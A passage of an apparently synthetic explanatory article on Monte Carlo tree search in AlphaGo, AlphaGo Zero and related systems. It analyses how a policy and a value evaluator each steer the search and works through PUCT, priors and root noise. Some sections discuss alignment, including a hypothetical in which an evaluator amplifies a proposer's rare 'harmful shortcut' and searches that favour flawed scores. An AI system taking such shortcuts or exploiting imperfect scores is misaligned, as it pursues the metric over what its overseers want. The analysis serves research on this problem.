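# Policy and value in tree search: which learned component steers the system

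## Tree search with a learned policy and a learned value function

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) chooses actions by building a tree of possible continuations, spending most of its effort on the branches that have gone well so far, and then using the statistics it has gathered to select an action. Researchers introduced the method in 2006 for programs that play the board game Go. A decade later, DeepMind's program AlphaGo combined it with two neural networks, a policy network that proposes moves and a value network that evaluates positions. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, 4–1 in March 2016 (Google DeepMind, *AlphaGo*).

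Systems outside Go also separate the component that proposes from the component that judges. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) names AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves formal mathematical statements, as the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture, and reports that DeepMind's current language models also use some of its techniques.

### Why Go defeats exhaustive search

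In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, each trying to surround territory, and the winner is decided only at the end. The game has no chance or hidden information, so every position has a definite result under perfect play. In principle, a program could find that result by working backwards from final positions, and so play perfectly without learning anything.

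Chess and Go have too many possible move sequences for a program to search them all. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, puts the number at roughly b^d, where b is the number of legal moves in a position and d is the length of a game. For chess, b is about 35 and d about 80, which gives more than 10^123 sequences. For Go, b is about 250 and d about 150, which gives more than 10^359. Many of those sequences lead to the same position, but merging them still leaves too many positions to search, since Hassabis gives the number of possible Go positions as 10^170.

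A program can therefore search only a tiny part of the tree, and it can limit the search in two ways. It can reduce the depth by stopping at some position and estimating the outcome instead of searching further. It can reduce the breadth by concentrating on the moves a good player might make. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo with current tools and explains it in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, points out that human players do both at a glance. They resign lost games dozens of moves before the end, and they pick out a few plausible moves from hundreds of legal ones.

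A policy, written p(a|s), limits the breadth of the search by assigning a probability to each possible action a in a situation s. A value function limits the depth by giving the expected result from a position if both players follow a given policy from there on. AlphaGo counts a win as +1 and a loss as −1, so a value of 0.2 corresponds to a 60% chance of winning. Value depends on who is playing, so a beginner may lose from a position that an expert would win.

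A value estimate is a learned prediction of this quantity, which a network produces in one pass without playing the game out. In a rollout, the program estimates the same quantity by playing from the position to the end of the game, choosing moves for both sides with a fast policy, and recording who won. A single rollout gives a very noisy estimate. Averaging many rollouts gives a better one, but according to Silver and colleagues, Go programs that relied on these averages alone reached only weak amateur level.

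In the search tree, each node is a position, each edge is a move, and the root is the current position. Each edge stores three numbers: the prior P, which is the probability the policy gave the move before any search had examined it; the visit count N; and Q, the average of all evaluations made so far below that move.

### One simulation, from root to leaf and back

No program could store the whole tree in advance, so MCTS builds the tree as it searches. It does this in repeated simulations, each a pass from the root to a position at the edge of the tree and back. (The survey *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021) uses "simulation" to mean only the rollout.) Each pass has four steps.

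The program first selects a path through the tree. At each position, it takes the move with the highest sum of Q and a bonus. The bonus is proportional to the prior and shrinks as the move collects visits, so the search follows the policy in early passes and shifts toward moves with good results in later ones. The program chooses the opponent's replies by the same rule, using values from the opponent's perspective. Selection stops at a leaf, a position whose continuations are not yet in the tree.

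Next the program expands the leaf. It adds an edge for each legal move, runs the policy network once on the position, and stores the resulting probabilities as priors. Because its networks were slow, AlphaGo added a position to the tree only after the search had visited the move leading there more than about 40 times.

The search then assigns the leaf a single number as its value. AlphaGo calculated this number by averaging the value network's estimate and the result of one rollout.

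Last, the program backs the number up along the path to the root. At each edge, it adds one to the visit count N and includes the number in the average Q, switching the sign from level to level because one player's gain is the other's loss. The more visits a move has, the less a single result changes its average. If a move has nine visits and an average of 0.20, and a tenth simulation returns 0.50, the new average is (9 × 0.20 + 0.50) / 10 = 0.23. If the move already had 999 visits, the same result would raise its average only to 0.2003.

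After thousands of passes, the tree is deep along the promising lines and shallow elsewhere. Świechowski and colleagues contrast this with the more even trees of older game programs.

When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, whereas the basic rule in the survey is to play the move with the highest average. Silver and colleagues chose the visit count because it is less sensitive to outliers. If time runs out when one move has 900 visits and an average of 0.30, and another has 4 visits and an average of 0.45, the higher average rests on only four evaluations, and one bad misjudgement could account for it. If the second move were really that good, further simulations would have kept returning to it and its count would have caught up. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang describes the visit count as a vote on the final move. When the most visited move and the move with the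 highest average differed, the match version of AlphaGo kept searching.

The prior helps determine where simulations go, so it affects the visit counts, as the evaluations do. In a short search, the prior's effect can be large.

### The parts of AlphaGo

Silver and colleagues at DeepMind trained AlphaGo's three large networks in sequence, using each to help train the next. The first was a 13-layer policy network, trained to predict strong human players' moves in about 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server. On held-out positions, it predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group.

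This network was trained to predict human moves, not to win, so the researchers made a copy and improved it by self-play. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and after each game the training procedure made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. The procedure did not identify which move had decided the game, but over many games good moves became more probable on average. The improved policy won more than 80% of its games against the human-trained one. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, without using any search, while Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move.

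DeepMind trained the value network third, to predict from a position who would win if the self-play policy played both sides. It first trained the network on positions from complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated about 30 million games of self-play and took a single position from each, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. One pass through the finished network was nearly as accurate as rollouts played by the self-play policy and took 15,000 times less computation. DeepMind wanted values under perfect play and used its strongest policy as a substitute, so the estimates still refer to play by that particular policy.

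AlphaGo's rollouts needed a much faster policy, so DeepMind separately trained a small one that matches local patterns of stones, using 8 million positions from human games on another server, Tygem. It predicts the expert's move only 24.2% of the time, but it chooses a move in 2 microseconds, 1,500 times faster than the policy network, which takes 3 milliseconds.

AlphaGo had two policy networks, one trained on human games and a stronger one trained through self-play by reinforcement learning (training on wins and losses). Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better when the weaker, human-trained network supplied the priors. They guess (their word is "presumably") that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best move. The value network, however, worked better when it was derived from the stronger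 self-play policy. That policy therefore proposes no moves in a match and affects the game only through the value network, which learned from the results of that policy's games.

### AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and the rules of the game and trained without human games. A single network that outputs move probabilities p and a value v replaced AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks. The search no longer used rollouts. It evaluated each leaf with v alone and expanded every leaf as soon as it reached it.

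The deepest change lies in what the policy learns from. In each position of a self-play game the program ran a search of 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds, and converted the visit counts at the root into a set of probabilities, π. It drew its move from π and played on to the end, where the rules settled the winner, z. Training then adjusted the network's weights θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

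The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third discourages memorising by keeping the weights small. If the policy gives a move 5% and 40% of the search's visits then go to that move, training pushes the 5% towards 40%. The next search starts from this better prior, so it achieves more with the same number of simulations, and its visit counts become the new target.

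A loop like this might settle on moves that the policy happened to favour early in training. To make the search try other moves, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind mixed random noise into the priors at the root during self-play, with a weight of one quarter. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within the first day of training.

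The version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol was intermediate between the two designs. It kept the rollouts and much of the original program, but DeepMind trained its value network on fast games played by the full AlphaGo program, including its search, instead of games played by the policy alone.

These differences affect how far a move can be attributed to one component. In the original AlphaGo, the prior came from human play and the value estimate from self-play. In AlphaGo Zero, the policy is trained on searches shaped by the value estimates, the value estimates are trained on games whose moves the policy helped to choose, and the two share most of their weights. By late in training, the prior includes much of the information from earlier evaluations.

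In Go, it doesn't matter which component prevails as long as the program wins. It matters a great deal when the proposer is a model trained to behave well, because search starts from the proposer's preferences and may move away from them. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) treats MCTS as one way of amplifying a policy, which means calling it many times to get better decisions. He asks whether amplification preserves alignment, roughly the fit between what a system pursues and what people want from it. If some method did, developers could apply it repeatedly, as AlphaGo Zero does, and obtain a system both powerful and aligned. Christiano thinks that letting a well-disposed policy "think longer" might qualify, but that MCTS aimed at a simple goal in the real world would not. He gives no argument for the claim about MCTS, and a commenter asked how he knew. The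 reply in the thread was that MCTS maximises whatever function it is given, and that strong enough maximisation of an imperfect function departs from what people want. On this account, alignment depends entirely on the evaluator. The reply doesn't address how far, or for how many simulations, a proposer that almost never suggests harmful actions could restrain the search.

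## What it means for one component to steer a search

In the reply to Christiano's commenter, alignment depends entirely on the evaluator, the component that scores what a search considers. AlphaGo chooses its move by visit count, which both its policy network and its value network influence. Popular descriptions tend to credit the choice to the policy network. Google DeepMind writes that the policy network "selects the next move" and the value network "predicts the winner", which suggests that the value network has no part in the choice.

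A component steers a search when it affects what the whole system does. It can do this in four ways: by selecting which candidates to consider, by setting how much of the search each one gets, by choosing among them, or by defining the standard for judging them.

### Candidates, attention, choice and standard

Candidates are the actions a search can consider. They must come from the proposer's support, the set of actions to which it gives more than zero probability. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in practice the number of samples limits the candidates more than the support does. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that if the best answer lies where the model puts very little probability, drawing more samples improves coverage only linearly. If an answer has a one-in-a-million chance per sample, going from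 100 samples to 200 raises the chance of seeing it from about 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

Attention is the share of the search budget (the simulations or samples a system may use before it acts) that each candidate receives. AlphaGo divides its budget using a version of the PUCT rule, which adds a bonus based on the prior to each move's average value. Choice is selecting one of the considered candidates to act on. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N complete answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

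The standard is whatever the evaluator's scores in fact reward, errors included. Most Go programs trained by self-play treat a win by half a point and a win by forty as equally good. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes a program, KataGo, that also gives some credit for the final margin x:

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

Here b is the width of the board, c sets how much the margin matters, and x₀ centres the curve (KataGo resets it before each search to the predicted margin). With c = 0.5, b = 19 and x₀ = 0, a win by half a point is worth 1.008 and a win by 19 points is worth 1.25. Suppose one move wins by half a point for certain, while a riskier move wins by 19 points 95% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point. The riskier move averages 0.95 × 1.25 − 0.05 × 1.008 = 1.14, which is more than 1.008, so KataGo's formula favours it. A program that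 counts only wins and losses gives the certain win 1 and the riskier move 0.90, so it would choose the certain win from the same candidates and forecasts.

People usually set the standard for a search, and they can set it badly. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and fixed code scores the results. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which uses AlphaEvolve to look for mathematical constructions, leaves the mathematician to design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics". If a score does not, the search still favors programs that score well.

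One component can also choose which answers to consider while another sets the standard for judging them. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) evaluates a language model's answers with a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and a verifier, which labels answers correct or incorrect. The verifier defines correctness, and the reward model only approximates it, perhaps badly. If limited resources allow the system to verify only the ten highest-scoring answers out of a hundred, the reward model determines which answers are checked, but it cannot make a wrong answer pass.

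### One Go move and one reasoning step

Silver and colleagues analyze one move from an informal game that AlphaGo played as Black against Fan Hui. Separate maps of the position show the value network's estimate for each possible move, the averages in the tree from the value network alone and from rollouts alone, the policy network's probabilities, and the percentage of simulations that each move received. The top move can differ from map to map.

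The rules of Go made that move a candidate, because the tree has an edge for every legal move, however improbable the policy network rates it. The policy network guided the search early on, and the accumulated evaluations redirected it later. Both affected the visit counts, which the system used to choose its move. The search judged moves by the chance of winning the game, as estimated by the value network and the rollouts.

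DeepMind trained the value network for games with a komi of 7.5, the points White receives for moving second, and therefore kept this komi even in handicap games. If the komi dropped to 6.5, White's half-point wins would become half-point losses, but the network could still score them as wins.

In a search over reasoning steps, one model can propose the steps and another can rate them. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) uses a beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at once. The language model writes four possible next steps for each partial solution. A process reward model, trained to score individual steps, rates them, and the search continues from the best. In the notation of *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), the language model supplies P, the probability of writing a step given the steps so far, and the verifier supplies V, the probability that the step is correct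 if the earlier ones are.

Here the language model controls which steps are candidates. If it writes the correct step 2% of the time, at least one of four samples contains that step with probability 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. In the other 92% of cases, even a perfect verifier cannot select it. By contrast, a Go program adds a move with a 2% prior to the tree as soon as it expands the position. The verifier determines which of the four steps survive and by what standard. It also indirectly affects later candidates, since the language model continues only from the surviving steps.

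How often the search consults the verifier also matters. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) illustrates this with a monkey that types at random until it produces Shakespeare, with a perfect verifier checking its work every few characters. Suppose the target is a 20-character phrase and the keyboard has 27 keys. If the verifier checks every character and the monkey retypes the wrong ones, the phrase takes 20 × 27 = 540 keystrokes on average. If the verifier checks only complete phrases, it takes about 4 × 10²⁸ attempts. In both cases, all the information about Shakespeare comes from the verifier, but the verifier can't add a letter that the keyboard lacks.

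### The swap test

We can measure how much the proposer steers a search by replacing it, keeping the evaluator fixed, and recording how much the system's behaviour changes. Restoring the original proposer and replacing the evaluator then measures the evaluator's influence. The tasks, search budget, selection rule and frequency of checking must stay the same throughout, because changing any of them could also change the system's behaviour.

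A test of steering should measure behaviour, such as how often the system takes a certain kind of action. Playing strength is a poor substitute because two evenly matched Go programs can choose quite different moves.

Whether the proposer changes what a search finds or only how much the search costs depends on the task. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve with an expensive language model as the proposer and with a much cheaper one. On a fairly simple problem about an inequality, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls to beat the best published bound, but it cost less overall. On a harder problem, it never reached the most elaborate constructions.

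A swap also measures only the difference between the two components being compared. Swapping a value network for a near copy will show almost no effect, however much value networks matter. Some systems have no separate component to swap. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that in ordinary beam search the "verifier" is implicitly the language model's own probabilities, so a new language model changes both proposer and evaluator. AlphaGo Zero uses a single network for priors and values, but a researcher can still swap them separately by taking the priors from one trained copy and the values from another.

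### Two proposers and two evaluators

In a hypothetical task with a harmful shortcut, a cautious proposer suggests the shortcut in 1% of its samples and a reckless one in 50%. One evaluator always ranks the shortcut first, and the other always ranks it last. The system draws some number of independent samples and acts on the one its evaluator ranks highest. The table gives the probability that it takes the shortcut.

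| Proposer | Samples | Evaluator ranks shortcut first | Evaluator ranks shortcut last |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cautious | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Reckless | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Cautious | 6 | 5.9% | about 0% |
| Reckless | 6 | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| Cautious | 100 | 63.4% | about 0% |
| Reckless | 100 | about 100% | about 0% |

With one sample, the evaluator has nothing to compare, so swapping it has no effect, while swapping the proposer changes the rate of taking the shortcut by 49 percentage points. With 100 samples and the evaluator that ranks the shortcut first, the system with the cautious proposer takes the shortcut unless all 100 samples avoid it, so the rate is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The other evaluator selects the shortcut only if all 100 samples contain it, which practically never happens, even with the reckless proposer.

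At 100 samples, the evaluator therefore makes the larger difference, but the proposer's influence depends on which evaluator it is paired with. Swapping proposers changes the rate by 37 points under the evaluator that ranks the shortcut first and by almost nothing under the other, so no single percentage describes the proposer's influence.

The proposer's influence can grow before it shrinks as the search takes more samples. Under the evaluator that ranks the shortcut first, the gap between the two proposers is 49 points with one sample and about 93 points with six. By then the reckless proposer has almost certainly offered the shortcut, while the cautious one probably has not. The cautious system catches up only with many more samples, and at 500 the gap is below one point. A developer who tested only a few samples could wrongly conclude that a cautious proposer becomes more valuable with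 every extra sample.

All of this assumes that the samples are independent, that the evaluator is perfectly consistent, and that the cautious proposer's rate is 1% and not zero. A proposer that could never produce the shortcut would keep the system away from it at every budget.

### What it means for a component to have a disposition

The cautious and reckless proposers differ in disposition, a stable tendency to favour some actions or outcomes over others. A disposition doesn't require wishes or intentions, since a glass has a disposition to shatter. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) discusses an account by Manley and Wasserman on which an object is disposed to do M in condition C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the cases where C holds. The account also allows one object to be more disposed to M than another. It suits a proposer that does something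 one time in a hundred better than the simplest analysis, with which the entry begins, on which an object is disposed to do M in C if it would do M were C to occur. On Manley and Wasserman's account, a proposer's disposition towards the shortcut is the rate at which it offers the shortcut in situations of a given kind.

An evaluator's disposition is to score some kinds of candidate above others when it is shown them. Suppose a value network overrates positions with a large, loosely held area in the centre of the board. The average score of every move that leads towards such a position will be higher than it should be, and the search will shift towards those moves even though the network never suggests a move itself.

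Researchers can observe such a tendency without any search. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that researchers had reward models score every token (a word or piece of a word) in their vocabulary as a response to a user's prompt. The highest- and lowest-scoring tokens showed systematic differences in values between reward models built on different base models, including the Llama and Gemma families. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models, controlling for the source and amount of preference data. A developer who swaps one reward model for another may therefore change the standard in ways nobody chose.

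An evaluator can even identify correct answers that it would almost never generate. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves a result of this kind for reward models that compute their scores from a language model's own probabilities. Such a model can reliably score correct answers above incorrect ones without raising the probability of correct answers by more than a constant factor over its starting point. If the starting probability is one in a billion, tripling it may be enough for the model to rank answers well, but it would still almost never generate a correct one. Testing what an evaluator generates is therefore a weak guide to which answers it would score highly.

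### Amplifying a disposition and revealing one

A hundred samples from the cautious proposer include at least one shortcut 63% of the time. If a researcher only reads the samples, the sampling reveals the proposer's disposition, because a larger sample makes the shortcut easier to see without changing its 1% rate. If the system picks one of the hundred at random and acts on it, it still takes the shortcut 1% of the time. If the system instead uses the evaluator that ranks the shortcut first, it takes the shortcut 63% of the time. The search has then amplified the disposition, because the whole system acts on it far more often than the proposer alone would. Replacing the evaluator with a random pick is a simple way to distinguish amplifying from revealing.

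The search only reveals the evaluator's existing preference for the shortcut. The evaluator would rank a shortcut first at any search budget, but a smaller sample may not contain one.

A search can also hide a disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fragile glass that would not break if struck, because packing material masks its fragility. The evaluator that ranks the shortcut last masks the reckless proposer's disposition in a similar way. The proposer's own rate is still 50%, and the behaviour returns if someone removes the evaluator or cuts the budget to one sample. The entry also describes the reverse case, a sturdy dish that breaks when struck only because a bystander who hates the sound tears it apart. Similarly, an observer who saw the cautious system take the shortcut 63% of the time might blame a reckless proposer, although most of the effect comes from the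 evaluator. Some philosophers deny that the glass is disposed to break at all while it is packed. This dispute matters little for a search as long as one states whether a rate belongs to the proposer alone or to the whole system.

Training can erase that distinction when, as in AlphaGo Zero, the policy learns to imitate its own searches. If developers trained the cautious proposer to match the system that chose the shortcut 63% of the time, and the training succeeded completely, a single sample from the new proposer would be the shortcut 63% of the time, and replacing the evaluator afterwards would not return that rate to the original 1%.

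## How the selection rule shifts weight from the prior to the value estimate

AlphaGo and its successors direct each simulation with the PUCT rule, in which the bonus based on the prior shrinks as the search grows. How quickly it shrinks determines how long the policy's preferences influence the search.

### The formula and its origin

At a position s, the search follows the move a with the highest

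Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value stored for the move, P(s,a) is its prior, and N(s,a) is its visit count. N(s) is the total visits to all moves from that position. The programmer chooses c, which sets the size of the bonus relative to Q. The 1 in the denominator keeps the formula defined for a move with no visits.

If a move has a prior of 20%, c is 1.25, and the position has had 100 visits but the move none, the move's bonus is 1.25 × 0.2 × 10 = 2.5. This outweighs any difference in Q, which is at most 1 if a loss counts as 0 and a win as 1. If 19 of the 100 visits had gone to the move, its bonus would be only 0.125. If the move keeps receiving about a fifth of the visits, that bonus falls to 0.0125 by 10,000 visits, a tenth of what it was at 100 visits. The bonus of a neglected move grows with √N(s), so the search eventually returns to it.

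The formula descends from work on gambling problems. Rosin (2009), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context*, considered a gambler who faces many slot machines with unknown payoffs and has a predictor that gives each machine a weight before the first pull. He had computer Go in mind, with legal moves as the machines and a quick analysis of the position as the predictor. His rule takes a machine's average payoff, adds a margin for uncertainty, and subtracts a penalty of (2/M) · √(log t / t), where M is the machine's weight and t counts the pulls. (A journal version followed in 2011.)

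Rosin proved that over n pulls the gambler loses at most (17/M\*) · √(n log n) compared with someone who always plays the best machine, where M\* is the weight the predictor gives that machine. The guarantee weakens as that weight falls. If the weight is 1 in 10,000, the bound is uninformative for about the first 800 billion pulls, because it exceeds the most a gambler could lose. Rosin notes that his constants are loose, but the dependence on 1/M\* is part of the result.

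DeepMind replaced the penalty with a bonus proportional to the prior and left out the logarithm. In *PUCT formula*, a post to a computer Go mailing list, Sheppard (2018) guessed that another team had put the logarithm back because the AlphaGo Zero paper was wrong. Gian-Carlo Pascutto replied that the original AlphaGo formula had no logarithm either.

### A good move with a prior of 1 in 10,000

Suppose a position has two legal moves. Move A has a prior just under 1 and a value of 0.5. Move B has a prior of 0.0001, about the size usually given for AlphaGo's move 37 and Lee Sedol's move 78, but its true value is 0.6. Let c be 1.25, and let evaluations return the true values unless stated otherwise.

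B has no average value until it is visited, so the program must assign it one. If that value is 0.5, the two moves have equal Q, and the bonuses determine which move the search selects. B's bonus is 1.25 × 0.0001 × √N, and A's is 1.25 × √N / (1 + N), since A has had all N visits. B's bonus becomes larger when 1 + N exceeds the ratio of the priors, so the search first examines B after about 10,000 simulations. Raising c would not make this happen sooner, because c multiplies both bonuses.

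After that one visit, B has an average of 0.6, while A's score is 0.5 plus a bonus of about 0.0125. The search therefore keeps choosing B, which overtakes A in visits at about simulation 20,000. It doesn't return to A until about simulation 640,000, when A's bonus has grown to 0.1.

If the program instead counts unvisited moves as losses, B starts from 0, and its bonus alone must exceed A's value of 0.5. Solving 1.25 × 0.0001 × √N = 0.5 gives √N = 4,000, so B is first visited after about 16 million simulations. Halving B's prior quadruples this delay, whereas it only doubles the delay if unvisited moves are assumed to be worth 0.5. The delay also grows with the value of the move the program already has, from about 660,000 simulations if A is worth 0.1 to about 52 million if A is worth 0.9.

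A misleading first evaluation can delay a move's next visit nearly as much. If the program that assumes 0.5 gets 0.45 from its first evaluation of B, the visit also halves B's bonus, which must now make up a deficit of 0.05. B then doesn't get a second visit until about 680,000 simulations. It would have needed a first evaluation above about 0.506 to get one immediately.

| Assumed value of B | First evaluation of B | First visit to B | Second visit | B overtakes A in visits |
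|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 10,000 | immediately | 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 10,000 | 680,000 | 1.36 million |
| 0 | 0.6 | 16 million | immediately | 32 million |

At the speed of AlphaGo Zero's self-play searches, 20,000 simulations take five seconds and 32 million take more than two hours.

Real programs can also be slow to recover from a bad first evaluation. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (Czech, Korus and Kersting, 2020) reports that PUCT often needs an impractical number of simulations to return to the best move when its first evaluations were misleading.

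### Unvisited moves and a growing c

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), applies AlphaGo Zero's method to other board games. It makes the pessimistic assumption, treating unvisited moves as lost. This surprised the developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, who learned it from DeepMind's later paper and pseudocode and reported it in *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018). Leela had estimated the value of an unvisited move from the value of the position before it, which is close to assuming 0.5 in the example.

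Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, start every unvisited move at a value of 0. This means a loss if values run from 0 to 1 but an even game if they run from −1 to 1, so the same starting value can delay a move by thousands or by millions of simulations, depending on the range. Rosin instead assumed that an untried machine gives the maximum reward, and relied on his penalty to delay the unlikely ones.

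The Leela developers also discovered that c is not constant in AlphaZero. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, give the formula, which with values from 0 to 1 is

c = log((1 + N + 19,652) / 19,652) + 1.25

The growth of c hardly matters in a short search, since c is only 1.29 after 800 simulations. It reaches 3.1 after 100,000 and 5.2 after a million. In the example, B's first visit under the loss assumption now comes after about 960,000 simulations instead of 16 million, and its second visit after the bad evaluation comes after about 130,000 instead of 680,000. The first visit at 10,000 simulations doesn't change, because c cancels out in that case. Leela had used a constant c, and its developers suspected that this was why the program would settle on one move in very long searches and never switch.

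### Root noise

The coefficient c grows too slowly to help low-prior moves in the short searches that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero use in training. If a search of 1,600 simulations counts unvisited moves as losses and the favourite move has a value of 0.5, a move with a prior below about 1% gets no visits. Training then pushes the policy towards the visit counts, so this move's prior falls further and the next search is even less likely to try it.

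Adding random noise to the priors at the root interrupts this loop. Trudeau and Bowling give the formula as P = (1 − ε)p + εd, where p is the network's probability for the move, d is the move's share of a random distribution over all legal moves, and ε is the weight of the noise, 0.25 in AlphaGo Zero. If d is 4% for B, its prior rises from 0.01% to 0.75 × 0.0001 + 0.25 × 0.04, or about 1%. Under the loss assumption, the search then first visits B after about 1,800 simulations instead of 16 million.

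Trudeau and Bowling point out that the noise makes the program train on games played by a weaker, perturbed policy. The noise also affects only the root, so it doesn't help the search explore an improbable move two turns later. For match play with large search budgets, Czech and colleagues switch it off, because most legal moves are bad and so most of the noise goes to bad moves. Instead, their program has a small chance, 1% in their experiments, of leaving the preferred line at random, usually near the root. It excludes the results of these detours from the averages of the positions above. In crazyhouse, a variant of chess, the change added about 100 Elo points at five seconds per move, which corresponds to scoring about 64% against the unmodified program.

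### Search as value minus a penalty for leaving the prior

The example tracks two moves through one search. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, describe what PUCT does in general. They show that the shares of visits it produces approximately solve an optimisation problem. If y(a) is the share of move a, the search tends towards the shares that maximise

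Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y), with λ = c√N / (K + N)

Here K is the number of legal moves. The first term is the average value of the visited moves. KL(P, y), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, equals Σ P(a) log(P(a)/y(a)) and measures how far the visits depart from the prior. The weight λ determines how strongly the expression penalizes that departure. It is roughly c/√N, so a search a hundred times longer has a λ one tenth as large. At each step, PUCT picks the move for which an extra visit increases the whole expression fastest. DeepMind had designed the PUCT formula by hand, without this optimization problem in mind.

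The exact solution is y(a) = λP(a) / (α − Q(a)), where α is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. If the search knows the values of both moves from the start, A and B have equal shares when α − 0.5 = 2λ × 0.9999 and α − 0.6 = 2λ × 0.0001. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives λ of about 0.05. Since λ = 1.25/√N, √N is about 25, so the shares are equal at about 625 simulations. B has 75% of the visits by 2,500 simulations and 87.5% by 10,000.

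These figures depend mainly on the gap in value and barely on B's prior. Even with a prior of one in a billion, B would draw level after about 625 simulations. A move with a very low prior draws level after about (2c/gap)² simulations, so reducing the gap from 0.1 to 0.02 would raise the number to about 15,600.

This happens because the penalty, KL(P, y), weights each move by its prior. It penalises the search for neglecting moves with a high prior, but adds almost no penalty for visiting moves with a low one. For example, an even split between A and B has a divergence of 0.69 from the prior, whether B's prior is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion.

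In the actual search, B needed 10,000 simulations to get even one visit, or 16 million if the program counted the unvisited move as a loss. These numbers differ from 625 only because the program did not know B's value. A low prior mainly delays the discovery of a move and hardly affects the choice once the search has evaluated the move well. If the prior is exactly zero, however, the bonus stays at zero no matter how many simulations the search runs. Rosin's results and those of Grill and colleagues both require every prior to be positive.

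Even after the search discovers a better move, that move's visit count takes time to catch up. In the example, B needs another 10,000 simulations to overtake A, although one evaluation has already shown it to be better. Grill and colleagues consider this lag a defect and propose using the exact solution in place of the counts. A program that did so would give B a probability of 87.5% after a single evaluation, whereas visit counts respond more slowly but are less easily distorted by a misleading evaluation. Czech and colleagues more cautiously propose raising the share of the second most visited move if its average is higher than the leader's. With their settings, B would become the program's choice at about 16,000 simulations instead of 20,000.

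Grill and colleagues tested their proposal on MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of its environment and searches with it. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 possible actions, the modified program learned faster and scored much higher than the original when each search had only 5 simulations. With about 24 or more simulations, the two performed similarly. Most of the gain at 5 simulations came from training the policy on the exact solution, because five visits spread over 18 actions are a very coarse record of what a search has found.

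As λ shrinks, the search relies more on Q, whether or not Q is accurate. Some searches over language-model reasoning become less accurate as their budget grows.

### Priors deeper in the tree

The two-move example also treats Q as independent of the policy, but Q at the root is an average over lines that the search selected partly by the priors of later moves. If a move's strength depends on a follow-up with a low prior, the search may visit the move often and still undervalue it.

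Maharaj and colleagues tested Leela on a corrected version of Plaskett's Puzzle, a chess problem in which White can force checkmate in 15 moves. The solution begins with a knight check and depends on a bishop sacrifice on the third move, when White is already behind in material. Leela's policy gave the knight check a prior of 7.4%, high enough for early visits. After searching 60 million positions, Leela still rated the check as losing. It had spent 7.4% of its search on that move and 92.5% on another knight move, which had a prior of 15.8%.

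That 7.4% comes to about 4.4 million positions. When Maharaj and colleagues played the first move for Leela, it found the mate after 5.5 million. The search from the root was therefore not far short of enough positions, but nothing in the search indicated this. Until the search reaches the mate at the end of the line, the sacrifice is evaluated as bad, and the first move's low average value directs simulations to other moves.

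If the opponent's only refutation of a move has a tiny prior, the search makes the opposite error and rates the move too highly until it finds the refutation. How long this takes depends on the number of visits to the position where the reply is possible, which gets only some of the visits made from the root. Replacing the policy while keeping the value network can therefore change the Q values as well as the bonuses.

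### Gumbel selection and sequential halving

PUCT's goal comes from the slot-machine problem, where a gambler loses money on every bad pull and so tries to keep the total loss small. That goal doesn't quite fit tree search, because a program that examines a bad move loses only time, and only the move it finally plays matters. *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025), which applies tree search to optimisation problems, gives this as the reason for using a different rule at the root, which Danihelka and colleagues proposed in 2022.

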